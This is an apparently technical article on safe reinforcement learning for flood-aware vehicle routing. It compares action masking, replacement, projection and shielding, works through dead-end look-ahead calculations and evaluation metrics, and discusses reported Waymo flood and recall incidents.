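| Proposed action with a penalty | −0.11 | 0% |
| Executed action | −0.42 | 82% |
| Both | −0.38 | 32% |

Proximal policy optimisation assumes that its training data come from the current policy. The check may substitute an action that the policy would almost never choose, which violates this assumption. Methods such as Q-learning can use data from any source. With TD3, a related method for continuous commands, learning from the executed action did slightly better than learning from the proposed one (−0.18 against −0.19). Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend the penalty where possible. They recommend learning from the executed action only for methods that can use another policy's data, which are the methods that the textbook's advice fits.

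Projection can also make learning harder. In the speed example, requests for 30 and 50 km/h both become 10 km/h and earn the same reward, so the planner cannot learn that 30 was closer to a permitted speed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect action aliasing. The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. If the penalty is proportional to the square of the correction, it is four times as large for the 50 km/h request, which is corrected by 40 km/h, as for the 30 km/h request, which is corrected by 20.

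Markgraf and colleagues tested such penalties on four control tasks. With an algorithm that chooses its commands at random, penalties greatly improved performance on two balancing tasks and slightly improved it on an energy-management task. They slightly reduced it on a navigation task, where the shortest safe path runs close to obstacles. A dry route often runs close to water too, so developers of a flood planner should test a penalty for corrections before relying on it.

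### Why replacement did better than masking in one benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues divide methods with hard safety guarantees into masking, replacement and projection. In their literature survey, they found 47 papers on such methods, and replacement was the most common. They then compared all three on two simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum upright and holding a drone in position while random forces pushed it. The drone could move only in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms and trained each version ten times.

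All three methods prevented every safety violation. On the drone task, replacing actions with random safe ones gave the highest average reward across the five algorithms and required fewer interventions than projection. On the pendulum task, the three methods mostly ended with similar scores, so the ranking depends largely on the drone results.

This is consistent with the success of masks described earlier, because a mask can do better than a penalty and still do worse than replacement. The experiments by Huang and Ontañón and by Zabounidis and colleagues did not include replacement.

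The mask that Krasowski and colleagues used for continuous commands partly explains this. It required the permitted commands to form a box centred on the middle of the full range, so it excluded some safe commands whenever the real safe set had another shape. In *Excluding the Irrelevant*, Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) later developed masks for more general shapes. On four control tasks, agents trained with these masks learned faster and reached higher rewards than agents trained without a mask. Stolz and colleagues also describe masking as close to standard practice when the planner chooses from a fixed set of actions, as at a road junction.

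But the box cannot explain all the results. With TD3, which used the box, masking scored −0.16 on the drone task and beat replacement, which scored −0.19. With proximal policy optimisation and a fixed set of commands, which needed no box, masking scored −0.25 and replacement scored −0.13. The standard deviations of these last two scores, 0.14 and 0.16, were larger than the gap between the scores, so this result is weak evidence against masks.

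Random replacement may have helped by making the program try more of the safe commands. In the junction example, it chooses the road back to S 42% of the time, compared with 27% under the mask. The extra variety helps in training if the policy has settled too early on a poor choice, but it wastes time on a real trip. The choice of replacement also matters. In the same drone test with a fixed set of commands, a fallback controller scored only −0.34 when the program learned from the proposed action, but the survey cites an energy-management study in which a fallback did better than random replacement.

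Recent work has not settled the question. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* still cites the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues as evidence that replacement performs best. Markgraf and colleagues compared only different ways of training with projection. None of these experiments used a road network, so they give little reason to replace a working mask with a check, though they do support training the planner with whichever safeguard it will use on the road.

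### Why the check needs its own flood data

A check that reads the same flood labels as the planner can still catch programming faults. If the mask forbids every exit and softmax therefore picks a road at random, the check refuses that road. It also catches a mask applied to the wrong exits. If both programs use the same copy of the labels, the check has nothing to refuse when the mask works correctly, so every refusal reveals a fault that developers should investigate. The check should test the road again with the newest labels before the vehicle moves.

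A check after the planner's decision cannot catch a wrong "dry" label, because it relies on the same label as the planner. Krasowski and colleagues note that hard safety guarantees in general require the program to observe the state correctly, within known error bounds, so developers also have to verify the system that supplies the observations.

In the earlier example of a 20-segment route, each "dry" label has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so about 2% of trips meet water. A check that reads the same labels leaves this figure unchanged. Suppose the check instead uses a second source that detects 90% of flooded segments, and its errors are independent of the first source's errors. The chance of an undetected flood then falls to 0.01% per segment, and about 0.2% of trips meet water.

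Sources that seem separate may share their errors. If half of the floods missed by the first source are certain to be missed by the second too, because both use the same terrain map, about 1.1% of trips still meet water. Two forecasts based on the same rainfall data would be a poor pair for the same reason. The planner and the check also need some separate code. If both use the same routine to match flood reports to streets, a fault in that routine makes both place the flood on the wrong street.

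A second source also causes false alarms. If it wrongly reports water on 1% of dry segments, the check refuses about 18% of completely dry 20-segment routes. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) warns that errors in a shield can rule out the best safe action. When the sources disagree, the segment counts as unknown, so under a hard constraint the vehicle must avoid it until a camera image or a new gauge reading confirms that it is dry.

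## What if every dry road leads to a dead end?

A vehicle can get trapped even if every segment of its trip passes the mask or check. In Case 3, S–A and A→C both stay dry while the vehicle drives along them, but they lead to the dead end at C.

Testing the whole route against a forecast before departure prevents the planner from leading a vehicle into a dead end. A planner that chooses turn by turn can also avoid dead ends if a calculation finds them in advance and removes every road that leads to one.

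### Marking the dead ends

The calculation uses pairs of a junction and a time, such as "C at minute 5", because a junction can be safe early in a storm and a trap later.

1. Choose a deadline, here minute 20, and list every junction at every minute up to it.
2. For each pair, list the segments that the vehicle could enter. Delete those that are flooded or will flood before the vehicle leaves them, and those that it could not finish before the deadline.
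3. Mark every pair that has no segments left, except at the destination.
4. Delete every move that leads to a marked pair.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there is nothing new to mark.

The remaining moves form the action mask. In Case 3, step 3 marks C at minute 5 because it has no exit. It also marks C at minute 3 because, although C–G is still dry then, the drive takes 4 minutes and the water arrives after 1 minute. A vehicle coming from A cannot reach C before minute 3, so step 4 deletes A→C completely. A–G is flooded, so the only move left from A is the road back to S.

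| Junction | Shortest dry trip to G (minutes) | Minutes at which it stays unmarked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S | 12 | 0 to 8 |
| A | 14 | 0 to 6 |
| B | 8 | 0 to 12 |
| C | 4, if the vehicle leaves at minute 0 | 0 |

A vehicle that is at A at minute 2 must turn back, and its whole trip takes 16 minutes. At S, the mask still permits both S–A and S–B, because A has a way out. A planner trained with this mask learns that S–A is worth −16 and S–B is worth −12, so it takes the 12-minute route through B.

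The repetition in step 5 matters when a trap lies more than one junction ahead. If S–A were also one-way, deleting A→C would leave A without an exit, so the next round would mark A and delete S–A. A rule that checked only one junction ahead would permit S–A, because A→C looks like a usable exit from A.

The deadline also prevents the endless driving between S and A described earlier. Each move uses up time and leads to a pair from which the vehicle can still reach G by minute 20. Even the worst policy can go to A and back only twice, because at minute 8 the mask allows only S–B, and the vehicle then reaches G at minute 20.

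### What the calculation needs

The program needs a flood forecast for every segment up to the deadline, and a wrong forecast undermines the result just as a wrong label does. It also needs upper and lower limits for travel times, not just an average. Suppose B–G will flood at minute 13, and at normal speed the vehicle leaves it at minute 12. If S–B can take 6 minutes instead of 4, the vehicle would still be on B–G when the water arrives, so the program has to delete S–B. S then has no safe route, and the vehicle should not set out. Where water also drains away, arriving early can be dangerous too, so the program must test every arrival time within the limits.

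The third requirement is a list of safe waiting places, such as car parks on high ground, and how long each will stay dry. In step 3, the program can treat these places like the destination and leave them unmarked. This loosens the mask, sometimes too much. If C counts as a waiting place and C–G reopens at minute 30, the mask permits A→C again, and a vehicle that takes it needs 34 minutes instead of 16. Developers therefore have to decide whether the planner may include waiting places in its routes or use them only in an emergency.

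The computation grows in proportion to the numbers of junctions and time steps. The San Francisco road map used for the evacuation planner in *GREAT-EER* has about 10,000 junctions. Over two hours in one-minute steps, that gives 1.2 million pairs of junction and time step, and 3.6 million moves if each junction has three exits. Every move leads to a later time, so the program can start at the deadline and work backwards, checking each pair once. This should take an ordinary computer seconds, and the program can repeat it whenever the forecast changes.

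Uncertain floods can make the calculation much larger. If 20 segments might flood, there are about a million combinations, and tracking them all would turn 1.2 million pairs into more than a trillion. A method that needs less computation treats each uncertain segment as closed from the earliest time at which it might flood. This is safe if the forecast covers that time, but it closes some roads that a vehicle could have used.

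### Shields that always leave a way out

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning call this kind of safeguard shielding. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) defines "winning states" as states from which some strategy keeps every possible outcome safe. On the example network, the winning states are the unmarked pairs.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* finds the winning states by treating the problem as a game. The environment chooses what happens next, within the limits of a model, and the program responds with an action. The shield permits an action only if the program can still avoid a violation whatever the environment does. In one example, a water tank must stay below 100 litres and can gain up to 2 litres per second. Once opened, its valve must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve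 above 93 litres, several seconds before the tank could overflow. A route planner makes a similar commitment when it enters a long one-way road.

A shield built this way always permits at least one action, provided that the trip starts in a winning state and conditions on the road stay within what the model allows for. If the vehicle still runs out of permitted roads, something outside the model has happened, such as a flood that the forecast missed.

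Many shields can't guarantee that the agent will always have a safe action. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call a shield "proper" if it can supply one in every state. Before deployment, they test for this with a realizability check, which requires a logical proof that some permitted action exists for every input the system could receive.

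Their experiments with a simulated robot show why test drives cannot replace the proof. The robot had to avoid obstacles and could not repeat a recent action in the same place, a rule meant to stop it from dithering. With some settings of this second rule, the shield ran out of safe actions in up to 336 of 500 test episodes. With another setting it never ran out, but the realizability check showed that it still could. Zero failures in 500 episodes is also compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.6%.

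The same conflict could arise in a flood planner. A rule against returning to the junction a vehicle has just left would stop it from shuttling between S and A. In Case 3, the rule would also remove the road from A back to S, which is the only safe exit. Developers should therefore run the marking calculation for every possible starting point, with all the rules in force. If it marks one, they have to change the rules, add a waiting place or refuse trips from there.

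### Trips with several stops

Looking ahead takes little computation for a trip to one destination but becomes very hard when a vehicle has to visit many places by fixed times. The program then has to track which stops remain, as well as the vehicle's location and the time. With 50 stops, there are about 10¹⁵ possible sets of remaining stops.

Bi, Ma and colleagues (2024) study this in *Learning to Handle Complex Constraints for Vehicle Routing Problems*, using a single vehicle that must reach every customer within a time window. In their four-stop example, two customers seem available after the first visit, but choosing the wrong one makes it impossible to reach the other in time. They show that computing an exact mask is itself an NP-hard problem, for which no fast general method is known.

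Their solver therefore checks only one stop ahead. It blocks a customer if, after that visit, the vehicle would be too late for at least one remaining customer even by going there next. The table shows the share of routes that broke a time window and the total time for 10,000 problems.

| Look-ahead | 50 customers, medium difficulty | 100 customers, hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77% (13 seconds) | 100% (21 seconds) |
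| One stop | 4.5% (15 seconds) | 31% (48 seconds) |
| Two stops | 2.9% (4.2 minutes) | 27% (35 minutes) |

Most of the benefit comes from the first step. The 77% probably exaggerates the benefit, because this solver seems to have been trained with the look-ahead and then tested without it. A similar solver that had never used a look-ahead failed on only 15% of its routes. This fits the earlier finding that a planner can come to depend on its mask.

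A second version trains an extra output to predict which customers the look-ahead would block, which saves computing time during training. With one-stop look-ahead during testing, it reduced failures on the hard problems from 31% to 13%. Zhang, Yu and Xia (2022) had already argued in *Constraint-aware Policy Optimization to Solve the Vehicle Routing Problem with Time Windows* that a mask alone leaves a routing policy unaware of its constraints, and they trained their policy to predict the current ones.

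With eight attempts per problem, the second version still found no valid route for 6.5% of the hard problems. LKH3, a strong conventional solver, failed on only 0.07% given about 3 minutes per problem, but on 97% given 0.9 seconds. Learned look-ahead is therefore useful when time is short, but it does not guarantee a valid route.

In *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems*, Bi, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out that a strict mask can remove too much. In a delivery problem with several kinds of constraint, it filtered out more than 60% of the stops and made learning harder. Their solver may produce a route that breaks the rules, and a second learned component then repairs it in about ten steps. They report better results than earlier learned solvers at six to eight times the speed on the time-window problem. A flood planner could repair routes this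 way before departure and then check the repaired route, but this would not help a vehicle that has already reached C.

### A bus that must get back in time

The evacuation planner in *GREAT-EER* uses a simpler form of look-ahead. A bus collects people and must return to a safe depot before a deadline. The mask permits a stop only if the bus can still drive there and then to the depot before the deadline.

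Looking one stop ahead is enough here when travel times are known, because every permitted stop leaves a complete route to safety. A flood planner could apply the same test by permitting a road segment only if a dry route leads from its far end to the destination or a safe place to wait. In Case 3, S–A passes the test because the vehicle can return from A and go through B, but A→C fails.

The guarantee no longer holds when travel times are uncertain, because the mask uses expected times. Suppose a bus has used 30 of its 60 minutes, and the next stop is 14 minutes away and 15 minutes from the depot. The expected total is 59 minutes, so the mask permits the stop. In the experiments, 95% of travel times fell within 10% of the expected value. With that spread, and if delays on the two drives are independent, the bus has about a one in six chance of returning late. Adding 10% to both drive times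 would raise the total to 61.9 minutes, so the mask would block the stop.

The planner relies on its reward to avoid such risks, since a late return earns nothing. In 100 test cases, a version that reacted to delays during the trip never returned late. Two sets of fixed plans failed in 15 and 9 cases, and the set that failed more often probably left less spare time. The result supports reacting to new information, but the deadline is still not a hard constraint. A planner with a true late-return rate of about 3% could also complete 100 trips without returning late.

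The same paper tests the planner with all roads removed from hazard zones. With one bus and one hour, the planner evacuated 57% of people on average, compared with 45% for a simple rule. But the experiment replaced any case in which the zone contained the depot or split the road network, so it left out the cases in which some places had no open road to safety.

### When no road is permitted

If a forecast fails, a vehicle can reach a junction where every exit is flooded. The planner may then choose a flooded road at random, as described earlier, but that is only one possible result. The table compares three ways of masking, using the earlier scores for the exits from A.

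| How the program masks a score | Result when it masks all three |
| --- | --- |
| Replaces it with −100,000,000 | Each flooded road has a probability of one third |
| Subtracts 10,000 from it | The probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, as if there were no mask |
| Replaces it with minus infinity | Softmax divides zero by zero, and the program stops or passes on an invalid number |

An error that stops the program is the easiest failure to notice, but even that is safe only if the vehicle stays on dry ground afterwards.

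Dead ends also cause a problem in training if the program ends the trip when no action remains and gives that state a value of 0, the same as the destination. In Case 3, with a mask based only on current labels, A→C is then worth −3, compared with −14 for turning back, and S–A is worth −5, compared with −12 for S–B. The planner learns to drive to C because the trip ends there after 5 minutes. To prevent this, the program needs to either give dead ends a lower value than any completed trip or use a look-ahead mask that keeps the planner away from them.

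When the program finds an empty mask on a real trip, it should hand over to a separate fallback routine. There are three main options:

- **Waiting on dry ground.** This works if the place will stay dry until a road reopens or help arrives. Kim and colleagues warn that a default safe action is not always available, and a junction in a hollow may flood next.
- **Turning back.** The mask already permits this wherever a dry two-way road leads back. At C, it would mean driving the wrong way along A→C, which breaks a traffic rule but not the flood rule. If the police closed the road to other traffic and allowed it, the vehicle could return through A, S and B and reach G at minute 22.
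- **Calling a human.** An operator may have a camera image or a phone report that the labels do not include. The vehicle still needs somewhere safe to wait, and an instruction for what to do if nobody answers.

Stopping also causes problems for passengers and other traffic, especially when many vehicles stop at once. Developers should therefore choose the order of the fallbacks for each type of place before the vehicle goes into service.

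### Taking the least flooded road

Another fallback is to let the vehicle take the exit with the shallowest water. This turns the hard constraint into a soft one, because the vehicle may enter water whenever the alternative is to stay put. At C the only exit is C–G, so the vehicle would take that road whether it is under 20 cm of water or 2 metres.

A planner can also learn to exploit this fallback. With a mask based only on current labels, it can drive to C, where the mask becomes empty and the fallback opens C–G. If the water doesn't slow the vehicle, it reaches G in 9 minutes instead of 12. The reward counts only travel time, so training favours this route. A penalty for using the fallback would have to exceed 3 minutes to make the route worse than the alternative from S, and 7 minutes from A. The look-ahead mask prevents this as long as the forecast is right.

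In some emergencies, crossing water is the safer choice. If the waiting place will soon be under a metre of water, driving through 10 cm may be better than staying. But allowing such crossings is a different rule, and somebody has to decide on it openly. The rule should set a maximum depth for each vehicle, state who may authorise the crossing, and require every crossing to be recorded as a violation.

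Developers can also state in advance how much risk they accept. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield with a "violation budget", the highest probability of breaking the rule still allowed for the rest of the trip. The shield uses sampled data to find a range for each probability it relies on and assumes the worst value in that range, so it doesn't need exact figures.

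Suppose a vehicle at A has a budget of 1%, and the chance that C–G floods before the vehicle has crossed it is between 2% and 5%. The planner may then choose A→C on at most one visit in five, because 0.2 × 5% = 1%. If the shield relied on a single estimate of 2%, it would allow A→C on half of all visits. If the true risk were 5%, this would lead to violations on 2.5% of all visits. With a budget of zero, the shield would forbid A→C.

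## What does strict compliance cost?

A planner that refuses every flooded road makes some trips longer and leaves others unfinished. Some of the extra travel and unfinished trips are unavoidable under this rule. The rest occur when the planner misses the best dry route, which better training or a better algorithm can fix.

### Separating the rule's cost from the planner's

Developers can keep these costs apart with four measures:

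- extra travel time, the difference between the vehicle's travel time and that of a reference route
- completion rate, the share of trips that reach the destination before a set deadline
- halted time, the minutes that the vehicle stands still because it has no permitted road or needs help
- violation rate, as defined in the first section

Separating the delay caused by the rule from the delay caused by the planner requires two reference routes, the quickest route that ignores water and the quickest dry one. In Case 1 these take 5 and 9 minutes, so the rule adds 4 minutes even with a perfect planner. A planner that takes the 12-minute route through B adds another 3. In Case 2 the route through B is the quickest dry route, so all 7 extra minutes come from the rule and none from the planner.

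The 5-minute reference assumes that a car can drive through A–G at its normal speed. If the water slows the car enough, the dry route is quicker, and if the car stalls, it doesn't arrive. The rule therefore lengthens the trip only when the car would have got through the water quickly.

Late information also lengthens trips. In Case 2, a vehicle that receives the flood label only on reaching A needs 16 minutes, and no planner could have determined at S that it should avoid A. To measure the delay caused by late labels, developers can run one search with perfect labels and another that receives the same labels as the planner at the same moments. Here the searches find routes of 12 and 16 minutes, so late labels account for the 4-minute difference, and a planner that also takes 16 minutes has made no mistake.

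Average reward combines all of this into one number. The table shows results for four planners on 100 trips in Case 1, with a penalty of 30 for each entry into water. A trip that never arrives counts as 30 minutes of waiting.

| Behaviour | Average return | Minutes per completed trip | Completed | Halted minutes per trip | Violation rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S-A-C-G every time | −9 | 9 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
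| S-B-G every time | −12 | 12 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| S-A-G on 10 trips, S-A-C-G on 90 | −11.6 | 8.6 | 100% | 0 | 10% |
| Waits at S on 10 trips, S-A-C-G on 90 | −11.1 | 9 | 90% | 3 | 0% |

The planner that enters water on 10 of its 100 trips has a higher average return than the one that always takes the slow dry road. The penalty is above 4, which is enough to make the dry route better in Case 1, but the violations are so rare that the time saved on the other 90 trips outweighs them. Average travel time is no better as a measure, because it ranks the planner with the violations first, and the planner that sometimes fails to set out has the same 9-minute average as the best planner.

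Averaging over dry days also hides the cost. If 50 of 1,000 trips fall under Case 2 and the rest are dry, the rule adds 7 minutes to each of those 50 trips but an average of only 21 seconds across all 1,000. Developers should report trips affected by floods separately. They should also separate trips for which no dry route existed, because the planner is right to refuse those and the refusals shouldn't lower its completion rate.

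### Masks that forbid too much

A mask can lengthen a trip more than the flood requires. If a wide safety margin closes A→C in Case 1 even though the wet road is passable, the trip takes 12 minutes instead of 9. Whether extra restrictions like this do harm depends on which roads they close.

*Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) tests this on three business problems. Its masks impose managers' rules of thumb as well as block impossible actions. In one problem, a company must keep its electricity use below a limit of 1.24 throughout a day of 96 quarter-hours. It may switch off the air conditioning at most three times, and the mask permits this only when the forecast load for the next quarter-hour reaches a threshold. A higher threshold means a tighter mask. The table shows the share of 100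 test days on which the trained policy stayed below the limit.

| Typical forecast error (standard deviation) | No mask, or threshold up to 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 23% | 31% | 61% |
| 0.40 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 34% |

Without a mask, or with a loose one, the policy never succeeded. An untrained policy chooses at random and uses up its three switch-offs within about the first 90 minutes, long before most of the day's load arrives. Because the reward comes only at the end of the day, the policy has little chance of learning which choices would have been better.

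The tight mask also blocked some useful switch-offs. If the real load is about to reach 1.30 and the forecast error has a standard deviation of 0.20, the forecast falls below 1.20 about 31% of the time, and the mask then blocks a switch-off that the company needs. The tight mask still did best because it prevented so many useless switch-offs. Stappert and colleagues tested no threshold above 1.20, but a high enough one would block every useful switch-off.

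Their inventory problem shows the opposite effect. A business orders stock without knowing future demand, and the masks keep its orders either close to or no smaller than the amount given by a standard ordering rule. When a lost sale cost four times as much as storing an item for one period, the masks lowered the average cost by about 2.5% to 5%. When a lost sale cost only as much as storage, the masks raised the average cost by about 4% with fixed delivery times and by 9% to 16% with random delivery times. The standard rule is close to the best policy only when lost sales are very expensive. The researchers seem to have trained one policy for each setting, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

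A flood operator's habitual rule, such as "Keep out of the riverside district when it rains", can likewise spare a planner many bad routes or close the only quick dry one. The operator can check by running a shortest-path search with and without the extra closures. In the example above, the route takes 12 minutes with them and 9 without. Stappert and colleagues also suggest adding new masks to a trained policy without retraining it. A route planner given such a mask may drive back and forth between S and A, so the operator needs to test it with the new closures first.

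### A learned policy against a tuned rule

A fair estimate of what learning contributes requires a strong conventional baseline. *GNN-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Coastal Emergency Response under Extreme Water Levels* (Sano, Casagrande and colleagues, 2026) includes one in a simulation of Lido di Venezia, the barrier island between Venice and the sea. The learned policy chooses emergency actions, not routes. Each hour it can deploy sandbags, close a road, open a shelter, send help to evacuate a zone or keep monitoring. The simulator automatically triggers the alert and the full evacuation when the forecast reaches the levels in the city's emergency plan.

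A mask removes actions whose conditions are not met. For example, assisted evacuation needs a passable path to a shelter, and the simulator treats a junction as impassable once the water there is 30 cm deep. The policy learned from tide-gauge records dating back to 1983. Its reward fell when residents were in flooded zones, when people had to leave zones that stayed dry, and when crews had to act.

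The researchers compared the policy with the best of 300 simple rules, which they chose on 16 separate storm periods. The winning rule deploys sandbags once, when the 12-hour forecast reaches 120 cm. On 18 other storm periods of 24 hours each, the average exposure (residents in flooded zones multiplied by hours) was:

| Method | Exposure in person-hours |
| --- | --- |
| Mandatory actions only | 2,424 |
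| Triggers taken from the emergency plan | 1,439 |
| Tuned rule | 308 |
| Learned policy | 262 |

The learned policy's figure is 15% lower than the tuned rule's, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 172 person-hours fewer to 34 more. The two methods had identical outcomes in 16 of the 18 periods, so the whole gap comes from two storms. In a second test, with uncertain forecasts and a limit on sandbags, a rule tuned for those conditions did slightly better than the learned policy, at 645 person-hours against 673.

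The policy found a good response without being given the rule's thresholds, which is useful when nobody knows what they should be. The study is weak evidence about harder decisions. One zone accounts for 90% of the exposure, and the simulator places the sandbags, so each storm has one good move and both methods find it. Sano and colleagues didn't train a version without the mask, so their results don't show how much the mask reduced performance.

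The comparable baseline for a learned route planner is a shortest-path search over the roads labelled dry, rerun whenever the labels change. If there is only one vehicle, travel times are known and the flood forecast covers the trip, a learned planner can at best equal this search.

Without the forecast in Case 3, the search sends the vehicle to C. Suppose C–G floods in 5% of such storms. The search then completes 95% of trips in 9 minutes and strands the rest, while a planner that has learned to avoid C completes all of them in 12 minutes. But an operator could get the same result by adding one closure to the search that bars entry to A→C in heavy rain. Developers should compare their planner with a search that includes a few well-chosen closures. Learning is easier to justify when the search would need hundreds of closures that depend on the wind, tide and rain together.

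### The Waymo flood recall

Keeping a fleet out of water can mean giving up service. Waymo temporarily paused its San Antonio robotaxi operations after one of its cars entered a flooded road during intense rain on 20 April 2026. Nobody was inside, and the current pulled the car in, according to KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026).

This incident led to the recall mentioned in the first section. The company described it in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it submitted to the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The car detected water that might be impassable on a road with a 40 mph speed limit and continued at reduced speed. More accurate flood labels alone would not have solved the problem, because detection worked at least in part.

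A soft constraint might have made the car slow down without stopping, but the filing doesn't confirm this. Waymo left the cause field blank and didn't mention reinforcement learning or explain how the car's route was chosen, so the case isn't evidence for or against a particular training method.

On the day of the incident, Waymo changed its maps and tightened its weather limits as an interim remedy, to keep its cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. This works like a broad mask. The car doesn't have to respond correctly to water, but it is also kept off roads that turn out to be dry.

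It also depends on knowing about the flood in advance. In Atlanta the following month, a passenger's normal 20-minute commute took two and a half hours because her Waymo got stuck in water three times, according to AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). She said that one of those times, the car drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Waymo said that flood measures were in place after the recall but that the streets had flooded before the authorities issued a flash flood advisory. It didn't answer a question about floods with other causes, such as a burst water main. Strict compliance didn't cause the 130-minute delay, since the car kept entering water, and she would have got home sooner if it had waited somewhere dry for an hour.

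NHTSA noted in its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that the final remedy was still under development, and it required an amended report describing the remedy. Waymo appears not to have published a final remedy by late November.

### Pausing the whole service

On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco and Waymo cars stopped in traffic. One blocked a flooded intersection and another was disabled on a flooded stretch of Bayshore Boulevard, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Waymo suspended service across the Bay Area at about 11 a.m.

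*Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (Infobae, 2026) reports that San Francisco's mayor counted at least five immobilised Waymo cars. One passenger sat at a flooded intersection for half an hour before remote operators moved her car to the right-hand lane. Another car had stopped in the lane with the least water, which other drivers needed. Waymo had monitored the storm for hours and reduced its fleet beforehand. Service resumed on Thursday.

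For the next storms, Waymo acted earlier, pausing service at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, before the expected flooding. It did not announce when service would resume (L.A. Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026).

Pausing the service before the rain keeps both the violation rate and the completion rate at zero. The loss depends on how many of the cancelled trips would have been safe. Suppose that 10,000 people want a ride during a storm and that water lies on every usable route for 200 of them. A perfect planner would cancel only those 200 trips. A pause also cancels the other 9,800, because the company doesn't know which roads are dry. With better labels and a car that reliably stops before water, the company could keep more of the service running. Until it has both, the pause may be the right choice, particularly on a day when the mayor is asking people not to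 travel.

Stopping in the road creates problems for other people that measures based on the vehicle's own trip leave out. During a power cut in December 2025, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes in San Francisco, according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. At least three got in the way of emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, cites these stoppages in arguing for a minimum standard for the "minimal risk condition", the state in which an automated vehicle may end a trip that it cannot complete. An evaluation should therefore count minutes stopped in a safe parking place separately from minutes stopped in a traffic lane.

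### When two rules conflict

A vehicle has to follow many rules besides the flood rule. In July 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company says its system may have failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. On 18 May alone, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction.

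The remedy improved recognition and ranked construction zones higher among hazards. By November, Waymo had filed another recall over closed freeway lanes, after California barred its cars from freeways, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo attributes the new recall to unusual circumstances, so the fault may be different.

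An earlier recall shows a conflict between rules more clearly. Waymo's cars had to stay stopped for a school bus with flashing lights, but they also had to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that a car waiting for a bus sometimes drove on because its software classified it as blocking the bus. The obstruction rule had been in the software for some time, but the problem began only in August 2025, when an update changed how the system predicted other vehicles' movements and made this classification more frequent. Developers therefore have to test for conflicts again after every update, even if the rules stay the same.

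Floods create similar conflicts. Pulling over is usually the cautious choice, but the passenger in Atlanta said her car first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church car park.

Stappert and colleagues describe two ways to combine masks, and both can fail on the example network. One permits a road only if every mask permits it. Under this method, a ban on U-turns, like the earlier rule against turning back, would leave a vehicle at A in Case 2 with no permitted road.

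The other method ranks the masks. If the higher-ranked mask forbids anything at a junction, the program applies only that mask. Otherwise it applies the lower-ranked one. Suppose that in Case 1 the police have closed A→C after an accident, and the flood mask ranks higher. At A the flood mask closes A–G, so the program ignores the police closure and may send the vehicle down A→C, although returning to S would satisfy both rules.

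A safer method starts with the roads that the flood mask permits and removes those that break the lower-ranked rule, unless that would leave none. At A in Case 1, this leaves the road back to S. In Case 2, the method lifts the ban on U-turns, which again leaves the road back to S. Someone still has to rank the rules. The flood rule can reasonably override a ban on U-turns, but not a rule against driving into people. If the rules that must never be overridden leave no road, the vehicle needs the fallback routine described earlier.

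### Exceptions for ambulances and evacuations

Some situations that seem to need an exception don't if each vehicle has its own depth threshold, as recommended earlier. For example, a robotaxi with a 10 cm threshold doesn't break the rule if it has to drive through 5 cm of water to clear a lane.

A real exception means crossing water beyond the vehicle's normal limit. The argument for allowing one is that delay can also kill. In Case 2, an ambulance reaches G in 5 minutes through the water and in 12 on dry roads. If a stall would delay help by 40 minutes, the crossing is faster on average when the chance of stalling is below 7/40, or 17.5%. If the patient cannot survive for 12 minutes, even a riskier crossing may be their only chance.

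However, the crew shares the risk, and a stalled ambulance can't help anyone else. The 17.5% estimate also depends on a reliable probability of stalling, which is hardest to get in deep or moving water. Making an exception therefore requires better information than following the rule. If developers build the exception into the reward as a bonus for urgent trips, the planner will trade off flood risk against urgency on every urgent trip, even when a dry route is only a minute longer. If a dispatcher instead opens one road to one vehicle for ten minutes, a person makes the decision and the mask still applies to every other vehicle.

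The case for exceptions is stronger in an evacuation, because staying put may be more dangerous than crossing a flooded road. In the Lido simulation, the mask blocks assisted evacuation once no passable path to a shelter remains, even if residents are still in a flooded zone. Sending help earlier avoids some of these situations without an exception, but a sudden flood may leave no time for that.

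Suppose 600 cars have to leave S in Case 2, the water will reach S in 20 minutes, and each road out can take 20 cars per minute. Under the strict rule, only the road to B is usable, so 400 cars get out and 200 remain. Also opening the flooded route through A would double the flow, so all 600 could leave within 15 minutes.

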